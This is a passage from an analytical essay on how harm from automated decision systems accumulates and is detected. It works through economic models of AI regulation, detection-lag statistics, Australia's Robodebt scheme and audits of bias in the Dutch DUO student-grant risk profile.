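*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that may turn out to be harmful after many sectors have adopted it. Each of those sectors then has some probability of being unable to switch back. The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even if they clearly harmed learning. Where a sector can switch back, the damage ends at once. All harm in this model therefore comes from ongoing use, but a shutdown may not end all of that use. If 30% of users in the constant-flow example could not stop, the share of harm prevented would fall from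 20% to 14%.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) also ties damage to current use, and shows that this can favour adopting a risky technology quickly. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 per period, with a 40% chance that it also causes damage of 3 per period. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But if that period reveals whether the system is harmful, its users can shut it down if it is and keep it if it is safe, which gains 0.6 on average in the next period. Ignoring discounting, the average gain over the two periods is 0.4.

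The argument is sound if harm ends when use ends. If a harmful first period also left residual harm greater than 1 in the second, the trial would no longer be worthwhile. Late discovery weakens the case further, because Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm within one period, so a period with no observed harm implies safety. When a harm takes seven years to surface, a first year without observed harm is only weak evidence of safety. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators should be able to require a restricted trial before deciding whether to release or withdraw an algorithm. Such a trial keeps the flow small while people learn, but a short one will also miss harms that take years to appear.

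*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives this delay more weight. In its model, a technology's scale can never go down, and some side effects become visible only over time. It recommends that a regulator cap the technology's growth rate and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. In the doubling example, a cap that held use at its first-year level would have reduced the harm by month 48 from 15 parts to 4. The shutdown would then have prevented 20% of the remaining total rather than 52%, but far fewer people would have been harmed. A shutdown may prevent a large share of the harm only because the system was allowed to grow too fast.

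*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) contains the closest match to the bath equation. Meng defines cognitive debt as the stock of work a person has produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct alone. Relying on AI adds new debt, existing debt grows because gaps in understanding lead to further gaps, and deliberate practice removes some of it. These three terms match those in the bath equation, except that the amount removed depends on how much the person practises, not on the size of the debt.

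In Meng's model, the debt does no visible damage in normal times, but under stress, such as an AI outage, it causes a loss proportional to its size. A shutdown is also an outage, so stopping such a system late would expose the accumulated loss all at once. This is a reason to withdraw the system gradually and give people time to practise, not a reason to keep it. However, Meng assumes the rate at which the debt grows, so the model can't be used to estimate how long a gradual withdrawal would take.

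*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models the spread of false beliefs. In each period, an AI system adds some distortion, people pass it on, and checking or forgetting removes part of it. If the AI's error stays constant, the distortion levels off when α(1 − δ)(1 − μ) is below 1 and otherwise grows without limit. Here α is how strongly the network amplifies what people share, δ is the fraction of distortion that checking or forgetting removes, and μ is the share of their information that people get from AI.

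They do not model a shutdown, but their formula oddly implies that one could make distortion grow. Without the AI, μ falls to zero and people rely entirely on each other. If α is 1.3, δ is 0.1 and μ is 0.2, the product is 0.94 while the AI runs and 1.17 after it stops, so distortion that was levelling off would start to grow by 17% per period. This could be an artefact, since the model doesn't include people turning to better sources when the AI disappears. Still, it shows that a shutdown can change how existing harm spreads, whereas the bath equation treats g as fixed.

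Other work uses the idea of a stock more loosely. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, apply pollution economics to the cheap, low-quality content that AI makes profitable. In *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), the stock is something good, a society's general knowledge, which declines unless human effort replenishes it. More accurate AI reduces that effort and so leaves a smaller stock. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) cites Sterman's work and argues, without a formal model, that AI harm is often delayed and amplified by feedback.

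The parts of the equation are familiar in AI research, but these works do not include measured values of g and d for a real system that has been shut down. Until someone measures them, the equation can show which facts matter but can't predict the outcome of a particular case.

### Where the equation fails

The equation requires harm to be a single number. That works for overcharged fees, but a total for the Dutch families would have to combine euros, evictions and unequal treatment. Even harms of one kind may not be simple to sum. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that accumulation depends on the order and combination of events as well as the number of small failures. Details that a person shares with a chatbot for separate tasks can reveal more when someone puts them together, so the tenth disclosure may do more damage than the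 first nine combined. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that privacy loss is hard to value and often stays latent until someone exposes or misuses the data.

Different kinds of harm are hard to add together. A partial solution is to track each kind separately and list what a late shutdown would prevent, such as 300 evictions and 2,000 unlawful checks. Anyone who wants a single figure then has to state how many checks they count as equal to one eviction.

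Harm can also get worse for each person the longer it lasts. Khan and Prithula give long-lasting harms more ethical weight, and the weight rises sharply if the harm is also irreversible. Counting cases misses this. Suppose a system wrongly refuses one person a month for 60 months, and each refusal goes on hurting until someone corrects it. By month 60 the victims have together endured 1,800 months of harm. A stop at month 48 would have spared the last 12 people, but they account for only 72 of those months. The stop therefore prevents 20% of the cases but only 4% of the suffering up to that date. (If every refusal eventually lasts equally long, the figure rises to 20% as the later victims catch up.)

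If every case worsens by a steady percentage each month, a larger g can account for it. But severity often jumps, as when a family with unpaid debts loses its home. The equation treats a case from last month and one from four years ago the same, although the older one may be much closer to such a jump. An agency that repairs the oldest cases first might therefore prevent more harm than the equation predicts.

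Unlimited growth is unrealistic too, because a spreading harm eventually runs out of things to affect. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) treats AI-generated text in training data as an infection that passes between datasets and models. Contamination dies out if its reproduction number, a measure of how strongly it passes itself on, is below 1. Above 1, it spreads until it settles at a steady level. The paper's baseline value of 2.62 is illustrative, not measured. The bath equation's exponential growth can describe only the early part of such a spread, so projecting it over many years would exaggerate both the residual harm and the cases a stop avoids.

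The equation has the most trouble with thresholds. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes how heavier use of AI assistance can reduce people's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, with an abrupt drop beyond a certain level of use. Percentages are of little use for a harm like this. Suppose a system adds one unit of strain a month and something breaks for good at 50 units. Stopping at month 48, four-fifths of the way through a planned 60 months, prevents the whole loss, but stopping at month 51 prevents none of it. If the breaking point is 40 units, month 48 is already too late. An operator who doesn't know where the threshold lies can't tell whether a shutdown would still be in time, and waiting for more evidence could make it too late.

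## Measuring the time between deployment and discovery

The calculations for a stop at month 48 took the date of discovery as given. In real cases, people can disagree about when the harm was discovered, and even when the system went into use. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a detection lag of more than eight years or less than zero, depending on the dates used.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Department of Human Services set up the scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The system used data matching and long division rather than AI. It compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain the difference online.

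By law, the benefit depended on what the person earned in each fortnight, but employers often reported only a total for the whole year. When someone didn't reply, or only confirmed the total, the system divided it evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as that person's actual income.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then gives up work to study. From January to June she earns nothing, truthfully says so, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her income for the Australian tax year, which starts in July, is A$26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so the system concludes that she hid A$1,000 a fortnight while on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400, she apparently received A$300 too much each time. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$3,900, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises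 it to A$4,290. In fact she owes nothing. (The benefit rules in this example are made up and simpler than the real ones.)

Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme. She had worked full-time for half the tax year and claimed a student benefit for the other half, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author analysed welfare data for the later public inquiry. Her uneven income was typical. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income all year, and the share was no higher than about 10% for any other payment in the analysis.

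That inquiry, a Royal Commission, described the scheme's scale in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by hand, but from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It was also hard to prove the system wrong, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year and the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months.

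### One scheme, many lags

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the start of the pilot to April 2015, and LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* dates the first legal warning to November 2014. The other dates below come from the Royal Commission's overview.

| Event | Date | Months since the pilot | Months since the national launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers warn that averaging does not fit the law | November 2014 | −5 | −22 |
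| Media and charities report wrong debts | December 2016 | 20 | 3 |
| An outside law firm's draft advice rejects averaging | August 2018 | 40 | 23 |
| The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, rejects averaging as sole proof of a debt | September 2019 | 53 | 36 |
| The government stops raising debts solely from averaged income | November 2019 | 55 | 38 |
| The Royal Commission reports | July 2023 | 99 | 82 |

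The table doesn't give the date when the scheme first harmed someone. It was probably in 2015, because staff in the pilot already raised debts from tax data when people didn't respond, but the month is harder to establish. The end date is also open to dispute. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement by Prime Minister Albanese, dates the scheme's end to 2020 rather than November 2019. Both dates make sense, because new averaged debts stopped in November 2019, but the government did not promise to cancel and refund the existing ones until May 2020.

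The choice of dates affects what one would do about the delay. Of the 55 months from pilot to stop, 35 came after the first wave of public criticism, so most of the delay was a failure to act on what people had already discovered. The public knew about the harm three months after the national launch, and government lawyers had seen the legal problem before the pilot began. A researcher who records only the 55 months might conclude that the harm was hard to detect.

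The department paused the online system in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who examines complaints about the government, was investigating, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, first gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, it handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said that the scheme had since changed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system followed the law, and the department that had paused the system resumed it.

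The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal in 2015. It cleared four other people. In both the Dutch scandal and Robodebt, officials gave a supervisory body false information. An external audit that wrongly clears a system can be worse than no audit. The damage was arguably greater in Australia, because ministers later cited the Ombudsman's report against anyone who questioned the scheme.

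Later warnings had little effect either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, set aside several debts on the grounds that averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. Since the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, few outsiders could see the pattern. The outside law firm's draft advice of August 2018 was never finalized. When a woman named Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero instead of defending the method in court. Only her case and Amato's led to the Solicitor-General's advice.

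Stopping the scheme in early 2017 would have prevented most of the harm, sparing about four in five victims a debt. On 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had averaged debts from the online system, while Albanese put the final number of victims at more than 500,000. The four-in-five estimate is rough because the 2017 figure leaves out the manual version of the scheme and the two counts may define a victim differently.

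Repairing the harm has already taken longer than the scheme lasted. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in 2020, but Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that the victims' lawyers later appealed the settlement. The Federal Court approved a second one, worth A$475 million in compensation, in June 2026. People who chose an individual assessment are unlikely to be paid before mid-2028. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

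### Why known cases make the lag look short

Even if everyone agreed on the dates, the average lag among known cases would underestimate the true average, because the harms that take longest to discover haven't been found yet.

Suppose organisations deploy ten flawed systems at the start of each year. In each group of ten, people discover one flaw after one year, one after two years, and so on up to ten, so the true mean lag is 5.5 years. After five years, people have discovered five flaws in the first group, four in the second, and so on down to one in the fifth. That makes 15 discoveries among 50 flawed systems, with a mean lag of 2.3 years. A researcher with a complete list of known cases would therefore report less than half of the true mean lag.

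Statisticians call this *right truncation*. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates it with COVID-19 deaths. A study in early April 2020 of people who had already died could include someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within days, so the disease seemed to kill faster than it did. Insurers have the same problem with claims not yet reported, as do researchers who study how long software flaws stay hidden.

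One correction starts with the longest lag and works down to the shortest. For each lag, it uses only the systems deployed long enough ago for a lag of that length to have been observed.

| Lag | Discoveries with exactly this lag | Discoveries with this lag or less, among systems old enough | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |
| 4 years | 2 | 8 | 1/4 |
| 3 years | 3 | 9 | 1/3 |
| 2 years | 4 | 8 | 1/2 |

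The first ratio means that a fifth of all lags up to five years last exactly five years. Of the remaining four-fifths, a quarter last four years, which is another fifth of the total. Repeating this down the table gives a fifth for each lag length from one to five years, so the corrected mean is 3.0 years.

That is the right answer for lags of up to five years, but it is still far below 5.5. No correction can recover the longer lags from these data alone. If organisations deployed only five flawed systems a year, and people discovered every flaw within five years, the data would contain the same 15 discoveries with the same lags. Only 10 flaws would still be hidden, compared with 35 in the original example, and a researcher couldn't tell the two cases apart.

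Researchers can estimate lags longer than those observed by assuming that the lags follow a particular mathematical curve and extending it. Seaman and colleagues warn that a curve may fit the observed lags perfectly and still be wrong about longer ones. This is a serious problem for AI harms, because users may notice some within weeks while others may take a decade to surface.

Rapid growth increases the bias. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) explains that when cases are growing exponentially, a sample contains too many recent cases. If the number of new flawed systems in the example doubled every year, starting from ten, the mean lag of known cases after five years would fall from 2.3 years to 1.7, even though discovery was no faster. AI use has grown quickly, so a falling average lag would be poor evidence of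 better detection.

The error can be large. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues, 2014) analysed 64 French cases of lymphoma, a blood cancer, in patients who had taken a type of anti-inflammatory drug. Correcting for right truncation changed the estimated average time from first treatment to lymphoma by at least 58 weeks. In the paper's simulations, the correction worked well when the observation period was long enough to cover 80% of the delays, but when it covered only 25%, the calculation sometimes failed to produce an estimate. Studies of recent AI systems may well be closer to the 25% case.

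With a public register of deployed systems, researchers would know which systems had run for five years without a discovered harm. Such data are *right-censored*, and standard methods handle right censoring better than right truncation. But many of those systems would be harmless, and researchers couldn't use the register to tell them apart from systems whose harm nobody has discovered yet.

### What data exist

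Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted to end, ranging from hand-written rules to machine learning. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, while the other 16 were still in use. The study gives detailed timelines for three:

- Tessa, a chatbot on eating disorders, had been running for 15 months when an activist posted screenshots of its harmful advice. The association that offered it announced its shutdown two days later.
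- Pittsburgh tested a system for predicting crime for 20 months before the public learned that it existed. After 40 months the city said the pilot had ended.
- Human Rights Watch began investigating Takaful, an algorithm that decides who gets cash assistance in Jordan, 29 months after its launch. It published its findings after 49 months, and Takaful was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

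Averaging 15, 20 and 29 months would be a mistake because the first period ends with public evidence of harm, the second with news that the system existed, and the third with the start of an investigation.

Across the 40 cases, consumer products were taken out of use sooner than systems that organisations used to make decisions about other people, who often didn't know that an algorithm was involved. Cases that ended through a court or regulator took much longer, often several years. But Johnson and colleagues selected cases with enough public information to reconstruct what had happened, so their sample favours cases that attracted publicity and excludes algorithms whose harm nobody has discovered.

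Incident databases are bigger but less suitable. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) puts the OECD's collection at over 17,000 incidents and the AI Incident Database at over 1,600 reports. News stories usually give the date of an incident but often not the date the system went into use, so the lag often can't be calculated. These databases also under-represent slow harms, as Mengesha and colleagues warned.

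Drugs and medical devices offer better dates, because regulators publish approvals and recalls. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, more than five years after its approval in the United States, when a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo. A trial in 2000 had already found more heart attacks, so here too the lag depends on which warning counts as the discovery. The recall date of an AI medical device likewise marks when someone acted, which may be long after the first report of a problem. Most such devices are recent, so the recalls so far will make the typical lag look short, for the reason given above.

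### How long detection takes at best

Some of the delay is unavoidable even if an honest operator watches the system from the first day. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 9% of applicants from one group and 11% from another. In a small sample, chance alone can easily produce a gap of two percentage points. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

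Here p is the average error rate, 0.10, and d is the gap, 0.02. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The formula gives 3,600 cases per group. If the system handles 100 a month from each group, collecting them takes 36 months.

By then the system will have wrongly refused about 72 more people from the second group than from the first. If it handled ten times as many cases, the test would give a result in under four months, but the system would still have harmed the same number of extra people, because the test requires that many.

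Larger gaps are quicker to detect. A gap of four points needs only about 900 cases per group, or nine months. Gaps affecting small groups take far longer to detect. If a minority has 10 cases a month, the test needs about 1,800 cases from that group, or 15 years' worth, even when the comparison group is enormous. Delayed outcomes add to the wait, since a lender can't count a default that hasn't happened yet. An auditor who repeats the test every month has a more than 5% chance of a false alarm overall, so each test has to meet a stricter standard of proof.

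None of this excuses Robodebt, because its flaw was in the rule, and government lawyers found it by comparing the rule with the law. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated government decisions available to independent experts. For simple systems, such a review is probably the fastest method, because it can find a flaw before anyone is harmed. It is less useful for a machine-learning model whose behaviour is hard to predict from its code.

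### Ways to discover harm sooner

Outcome monitoring means recording what happens after each decision and looking for unexpected results. In the Robodebt pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, a clear sign that the automated system would average the incomes of most people it wrote to. The department could have foreseen this, but it launched the system nationally without a proper evaluation. The main weakness of outcome monitoring is that some outcomes can never be seen. A lender can see which borrowers fail to repay, but not which of the people it refused would have repaid.

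Operators can address this with random control groups, either by letting a random sample of people bypass the system or by having staff check a random sample of its decisions. Checking 100 randomly chosen Robodebt debts against payslips would almost certainly have exposed the problem, because so few people had stable incomes. The operator would still need thousands of cases to detect a two-point gap. The checkers also have to use a sound standard, which the Dutch benefits office's random checks lacked. Control groups can also pose an ethical problem, because people in one group may get worse decisions while the test runs.

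Mining complaints is cheaper and needs no cooperation from the operator. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model flagged 575,000 of them as describing harms or fears related to AI. Privacy breaches by AI agents and grief over discontinued AI companions were among the growing concerns.

To test the filter, two researchers checked 50 posts that it had flagged and 50 that it had rejected. About 30% of the flagged posts were mistakes. Rowe and colleagues report that the filter caught 97% of the relevant posts, but that rate is for a sample in which half the posts were flagged. Their figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. If 2% of all rejected posts were relevant, the filter missed around 100,000 and caught closer to 80% of the relevant posts, though an estimate based on one post is very uncertain.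 The filter may be good enough for an early warning, but not for counting victims.

The larger limitation is that people complain only about harms they notice. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge, so welfare claimants in another country might barely appear in the data. Complaint mining seems promising for chatbots and other consumer products, but much less for a hidden risk score. With Robodebt, it might have brought public discovery forward by a few weeks, since the newspapers were already full of complaints within three months of the national launch.

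Shortening the rest of the delay would have required someone to act on the complaints. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations address this, including a body with the power to audit automated decisions, better ways for front-line staff to report problems, publication of important tribunal decisions, and a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. A more modest recommendation would give the Department of Social Services three months to have draft legal advice finalised or record why it chose not to. Under that rule, the department would have had to do one or the other with the August 2018 draft by November 2018, twelve months before the scheme stopped.

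## Biased scoring systems exposed by outside audits

An independent expert could have found Robodebt's flaw by comparing its rule with the law. Bias in a risk score is often harder to find, because every rule in it can look reasonable. The Dutch student finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. These criteria were public from 2012, yet DUO used them until June 2023. That month, journalists reported that almost all the students who had hired a lawyer to fight its accusations had a migration background.

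The detection lag was about eleven years, from the full launch in 2012 to the journalists' report. Measuring the bias took almost another year and required data from the national statistics office.

### How DUO chose whom to visit

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. In 2024 the difference for a vocational student was about €206 a month. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* explains that after a newspaper reported abuse in 2009, the government let DUO visit homes unannounced and fine students. It also lowered the burden of proof. DUO no longer had to show that a student lived with their parents, only that the student plausibly did not live at their registered address.

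DUO's algorithm gave everyone with the larger grant a risk score from 0 to 180. Younger students and those who lived close to their parents got more points. The algorithm then multiplied the points by 1.2 for students at the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. If age and distance gave a student 50 points, someone at the lowest vocational levels ended up with 60, which DUO classed as high risk. A university student with the same 50 points ended up with 40, an average risk.

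The profile was simple arithmetic and did not update itself based on its results. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first of two reports by a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, states that no AI was involved. The weights had no documented basis. Officials exchanged ideas at a workshop in March 2010, tried the profile on 80 addresses and judged the result by experience and common sense. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a study the education ministry commissioned from the consultancy, drew on 52 interviews and about 3,500 documents. It found no risk analysis behind the criteria and no formal validation of them.

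A DUO employee chose which students to visit by working down the list from the highest scores and applying further criteria. Living with a relative or in a small home with many residents counted against a student, while living in student housing usually ruled out a visit. Living near one's parents counted in both the score and the manual selection. In 2014, students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

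### Why the pattern stayed hidden

Students who received a visit knew only about their own. In 2020, DUO sent an email to one of these students and 28 others and mistakenly left their addresses visible. The student noticed that almost none of the surnames were Dutch and told a lawyer, who raised possible bias with DUO and then in court. DUO replied that its criteria were objective, and the court did not investigate the profile.

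DUO couldn't easily have checked this itself, because it held no data on ethnicity. European privacy law restricts collecting such data, partly to prevent discrimination, but this also makes discrimination harder to detect. DUO treated the fact that its model didn't use ethnicity as evidence that the model was fair. The childcare benefits scandal prompted a review in 2019, but the review examined only whether the model discriminated directly, and concluded that it didn't. A government inventory of risk models came to a similar conclusion in 2021.

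But a neutral-looking criterion can act as a *proxy* for a protected characteristic if the two are strongly correlated. More than 40% of the students who lived within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European migration background, compared with 11% of those who lived over 50 kilometres away. (Here that means the student or a parent was born outside Europe.) The lowest levels of vocational education were another strong proxy. Age worked slightly in favour of students with this background, because they were older on average and the algorithm gave younger students more points.

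DUO had some warning of the risk of bias, though accounts differ on how much, and nobody had the figures to prove the bias. Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, journalists or lawyers had pointed out the risk, but it relied on documents that DUO supplied. PwC found four clear signals between 2010 and 2023, including concerns about vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. At least two lawyers confirmed to Amnesty International that they had raised the subject.

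### How checks can confirm a suspicion

Another reason for the delay is that an agency finds more misuse wherever it looks more often. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 members, and 10% of each group misuse a grant. An agency can make 200 checks a year. It slightly suspects group A at first, so it gives that group 120 of the checks. Each year it then moves 20 checks to the group where it found more cases.

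| Year | Checks in A | Checks in B | Cases found in A | Cases found in B | A's share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 2 | 140 | 60 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| 3 | 160 | 40 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 180 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 200 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

By the fifth year, the agency's records show offenders only in group A, although the groups behave identically. If the agency instead divided its checks in proportion to the cases found, the split would stay at 120 and 80 forever, so the bias would neither grow nor shrink.

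Counting cases per check would expose the error, because the agency finds misuse in 10% of checks in both groups. Random checks are better, since they also cover people the agency would never have suspected.

The childcare model learned partly from its own selections, but DUO's weights were fixed, so its score could not drift in this way. DUO regarded its profile as effective because targeted checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, while random samples found it in only 3.6% and 3.8%. DUO's yearly evaluations covered costs and benefits, and it stopped even those after 2017.

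### What the outside investigations found

The journalists had asked 32 lawyers about their clients and found that 367 of 376 students had a migration background. People who hire lawyers are not a random sample, so this was a reason to investigate further rather than a reliable measurement. National statistics later supported the finding, showing that students with a non-European background made up between 79% and 85% of those who filed formal objections in the four years examined.

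PwC had no data on individual ethnicity, so it compared students from neighbourhoods where many or few residents had a migration background. It applied the *four-fifths rule* from American employment law. For a fraud check, this means dividing the majority's chance of selection by the minority's, and a result below 0.8 indicates a disproportionate effect. Neighbourhood is a crude substitute for a student's own background, but the government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, after PwC's report.

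Better figures became available in May. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had worked out the origins of more than 300,000 students but released only group totals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to follow the students through each step. The table shows the figures for 2014.

| Group | Students | Share with a non-European background |
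|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the larger grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk according to the algorithm | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Visited at home | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk score and 6.2 times as likely to get a visit. They were also 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse. The manual selection therefore added more to the disparity than the algorithm did. Even among students with a high-risk score, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin.

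Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual employees were prejudiced, and suggests the work instructions may be responsible. Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* points out that students who lived with a brother or an aunt came under suspicion even though the law entitled them to the larger grant. If DUO had switched off only the algorithm, employees following the same instructions would probably still have visited far too many of these students. In June 2023, DUO replaced the whole selection process with random checks.

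Auditors sometimes have no data on origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that looks for unfairly treated groups without knowing in advance who they are. The method starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly splits the cluster in which the risk labels vary most, putting similar students together, until the clusters reach a minimum size. The researchers then tested the differences between clusters on the fifth of the students they had kept out of the search, because a search for the most extreme cluster will always find differences, even in random data.

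They found three clusters. In one, 50% of students were high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. By their estimate, 41% of the students in the first cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10%. It isn't surprising that the method found clusters with different scores, since it sorted students by the same three criteria that the algorithm used to score them. What it offers an auditor is a description, in this case of vocational students who live near their parents. Someone still has to recognise who those students tend to be. Holstege and colleagues agree that the tool can only start an investigation. (Several of them worked for Algorithm Audit, so this was not an independent check of its findings.)

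### Which measure of bias counts

The audits use "bias" in a statistical sense. The education minister explained in an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, that it means the selection changed the mix of students disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended this. There are several ways to measure disproportion, and their results can conflict.

Suppose 10% of group A and 5% of group B misuse a grant, and each group has 1,000 members. An agency's score leads it to check 200 people in A and 100 in B, and these checks catch every offender. Half the checks in each group find misuse, so the score seems equally accurate for both. Yet the agency checks 100 of the 900 innocent people in A, or 11%, compared with 50 of the 950 in B, or 5%. It could equalise those rates by checking fewer people in A or more in B, but then the groups would differ in how often checks find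 misuse or in the share of offenders caught. When the groups' real rates of misuse differ, an imperfect score can't make all three measures equal.

DUO's figures contain a similar conflict. The percentages below follow from Algorithm Audit's counts for 2014.

| Measure | Non-European background | All other students |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk score | 28% | 14% |
| Home visit | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Home visit that found no misuse | 1.3% | 0.4% |
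| Share of visits that found misuse | 60% | 17% |

The first three rows show that the process put a heavier burden on students with a non-European background. The last row could serve as a defence, because if visits to one group find misuse more than three times as often, an agency that wants to catch as many offenders as possible has reason to visit that group more often.

Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of misuse cases found among students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. The counts only partly support this. Recorded misuse was about 22 times as common among these students as among everyone else. They were visited about 6 times as often, and each visit was 3.6 times as likely to end in a finding of misuse, which extra checking alone doesn't explain.

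Real differences in behaviour could explain the disparity, or inspectors may have accepted weaker evidence against some students. DUO made the findings itself, under a low standard of proof, and Ad Valvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that a few talks with neighbours were sometimes enough. However, students of all origins succeeded equally often when they formally objected. If inspectors had wrongly accused one group much more often, a larger share of its objections should have succeeded. This is only weak evidence in DUO's favour, because DUO also decided the objections.

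The random samples can't settle the matter. The 2014 sample of 387 students included about 14 cases of misuse, too few to compare groups. But it does suggest that the records cover only a small share of offenders. If 3.6% of all recipients misused the grant, as in the sample, there were about 9,000 offenders, and DUO caught 1,240 of them, or roughly one in seven. The 86.3% in the earlier table describes only those DUO caught.

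Holstege and colleagues compared the shares of each group with a high-risk score, a measure known as *demographic parity*. They chose it partly because European law on indirect discrimination starts from a rule's effect on different groups, and partly because they had a score for nearly everyone but knew the outcome for only 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed. The legal reason is the better one, but unequal shares alone don't prove unlawful discrimination. A government may justify them if it has a legitimate aim and its method is appropriate and necessary.

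The random samples gave no consistent support for DUO's use of age or education as criteria, though they gave some for distance. So even someone who cares only about accuracy has reason to reject two of the three criteria. This seems the strongest argument against the score, because it doesn't depend on which measure of fairness one prefers.

The government and the Dutch data protection authority disagreed about whether DUO's discrimination was direct or indirect. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, while indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The government admitted indirect discrimination. The data protection authority called it direct, because DUO had treated students differently on each criterion without an objective justification. Amnesty International objects that the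 authority did not properly analyse which protected characteristics were involved. It argues that DUO discriminated by both race and social position, given the low status of vocational education in the Netherlands.

Amnesty International also points out that strictly random checks can't discriminate. But to find 1,240 cases at a rate of 3.6%, DUO would have had to check over 34,000 students in 2014, nearly all of them innocent. An agency that wants to avoid that many intrusions has to accept that it will catch fewer offenders, or develop a selection method it can justify.

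### Refunds and compensation

In October 2024 a district court annulled one of DUO's decisions about a student because DUO had selected the student using a discriminatory profile. The following month the government announced that it would reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks since 2012. Dutch News puts the cost at €61 million for about 10,000 people.

DUO didn't start paying until September 2025. In April 2026 the education minister accepted that the state was liable for other damage. Under the plan in Ministerie van OCW's *Schadeafhandeling na indirecte discriminatie controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2026), the roughly 10,000 students whom DUO penalised can choose between €2,000 plus interest and an individual assessment, which may give them less. About 12,000 others, who had a visit but no penalty, can get €500. The plan also covers students from earlier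 pilots, whom DUO can't reliably identify.

The minister expects the refunds to take until 2028 and the last individual cases until 2030, seven years after the system stopped. The budget is €80 million, about half of it for administration. The standard offers to the two main groups total about €26 million before interest, so administration may cost more than those offers.

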